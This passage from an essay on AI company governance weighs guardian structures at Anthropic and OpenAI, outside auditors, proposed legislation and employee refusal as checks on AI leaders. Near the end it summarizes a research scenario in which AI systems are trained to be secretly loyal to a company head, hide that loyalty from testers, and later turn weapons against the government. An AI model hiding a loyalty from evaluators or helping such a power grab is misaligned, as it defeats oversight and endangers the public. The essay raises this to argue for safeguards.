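Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the four directors who dismissed Altman put the investors at risk. Three of the four then lost their seats, Altman returned, and several safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed both the investors and their own mission. Anthropic had avoided such a crisis, and they thought one reason might be that its investors can remove its guardians, since guardians who can lose their posts are less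 likely to go too far.

Three companies are a very small sample, and the two failures could have another explanation. Unilever bypassed the directors of Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's staff and largest investor could leave. The guardians may have failed because they had too little power to enforce their decisions, and making them easier to dismiss would not have solved that problem. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes, though this does not make the argument wrong.

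The two scholars write mainly about the risk to investors. They acknowledge that the power to remove guardians would make guardians much less able to protect society. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because rivals without guardians will take up any profitable work those companies turn down. They preferred Anthropic's structure largely because of a power that outside investors seem to have lost in the flotation.

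Fried told Gioino that anyone designing a company's governance should look beyond the people there now and "imagine successors who are not as congenial". This is his most useful advice, and it does not depend on the points above. It is a milder form of Hume's maxim that a system of government should be designed as if everyone were a knave. Anyone can apply it by judging a company's rules without considering who currently holds each position.

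The structures involving Founder LLC and the OpenAI Foundation are considerably better than nothing, but both depend on the character of people whom the public did not choose and cannot remove. If seven people who cared mainly about their own wealth took over Founder LLC, they could elect three directors, block any shareholder proposal, and overrule the trust if the employees went along with them. If Altman's most loyal friends replaced the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, they would still have the power to halt a release but would not use it.

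### Auditors, evaluators and legislators

Most people an AI disaster could harm have no vote in either structure. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than any insurer would cover. Even if every founder and trustee behaved perfectly, outsiders would still live under what Pettit calls domination unless someone accountable to them could intervene.

In September 2026, Altman asked the world to trust AI companies, while Amodei warned against relying on their self-regulation. Amodei's position was stronger, because trust is reasonable only when somebody can check whether it is justified.

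For example, METR concluded that the August risk report from his own company, Anthropic, had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Honest people can easily misjudge how fast their own work is going, so a character test would probably not have prevented the error. METR, an outside group with access to internal data, found it. But METR depended on Anthropic for that access and could only publish its opinion. It had no power to make the company correct the report or delay a model.

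The American government has begun to make outside review more regular. In September, several companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so they will choose their auditors before they have to meet the standards.

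An auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning even more from it as a consultant, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Companies could reduce this problem by letting the government assign auditors from an approved list. They would also need to let the auditor report directly to officials, so that a leader who dislikes the findings can't suppress them.

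Amodei's November proposals would go much further, because they would have the force of law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. He also wants the government to be able to block a risky training run, and he wants companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The assessments and tests would mainly produce information. The power to block would let the government stop, in advance, a leader who had that information and still wanted to go ahead.

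This power would also need limits. An official who can stop a company's most important project can use that power to punish its chief executive for criticising the president. A judge found that the broadcasting regulator had probably punished ABC for such criticism. Congress could require the government to publish its technical reasons and could give the company a fast appeal to a court, with the training run on hold during the appeal. If the official was wrong, the company would lose some time, but that loss is much smaller than the one the law is meant to prevent.

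Unlike a trust or a foundation, such a law would apply to every leading company in the country, regardless of whether the founders were distinctly equipped to be stewards or had ever thought about stewardship.

### Staff who can refuse

Leaders also need other people to carry out their orders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi, and no class of shares gives a leader the power to make them write code. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

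A refusal does not need a majority. Suppose that a chief executive wants to hide a dangerous flaw from regulators, that she needs the help of 50 people, and that each has a 5 percent chance of reporting her. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If she needs only three people, the chance falls to about 14 percent. The numbers are invented, and real employees influence each other, but the example shows how a large staff can be a strong check even if most employees are timid.

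Employees' power over leaders does not always serve the public. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring Altman back, when many of them had shares to sell. Employees who believe in a company's mission may also help hide a problem because they think exposing it would help a worse rival. Staff are best at stopping acts that would shock almost anyone, because a leader then cannot count on loyalty or self-interest to keep all of them quiet.

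AI could remove employees' check on a company's leader by doing their work. Zvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using its AI to build better AI. Human researchers would then have less to do, and fewer of them would see what the company was building. If the AI systems simply obeyed, a leader could use them to do things that no human team would have agreed to do.

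Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how this might end in their work on AI-enabled coups, published by the research organisation Forethought. The head of an AI company tells the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems train their successors to have the same loyalty, and hide it from the people who test them. The armed forces need the best AI available, so they eventually put the systems in charge of drones and other weapons. When the head of the company gives the signal, the weapons obey him instead of the government.

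An ordinary coup is much harder to carry out than one using loyal machines, because soldiers can refuse to take part. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader with loyal machines would not face that risk, and would need only enough of them to seize a few key places and deter everyone else from resisting.

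The scenario requires several things to go wrong together, and nobody has shown that an AI system could hide such a loyalty through years of testing. But each step replaces people who might have refused, so the leader's character, which nobody would be checking, would matter more as the plan advanced.

Developers could restore part of the check by training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and by letting outside experts examine them for hidden loyalties. The systems should refuse openly and still let people switch them off. An AI that secretly sabotaged orders it disliked would be as hard to oversee as a leader who lied to her board. Someone also has to decide which orders the systems will refuse, and the protection fails if a leader can quietly change those rules.

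A company can make such a change difficult by requiring several employees from different departments to approve it, and by automatically sending a record to an outside auditor. If each of ten approvers had a 5 percent chance of reporting a wrongful change, the chance that at least one would report it is about 40 percent. That is much lower than with 50 people, so the company should choose approvers who are willing to object, and the chief executive should not be able to dismiss them.
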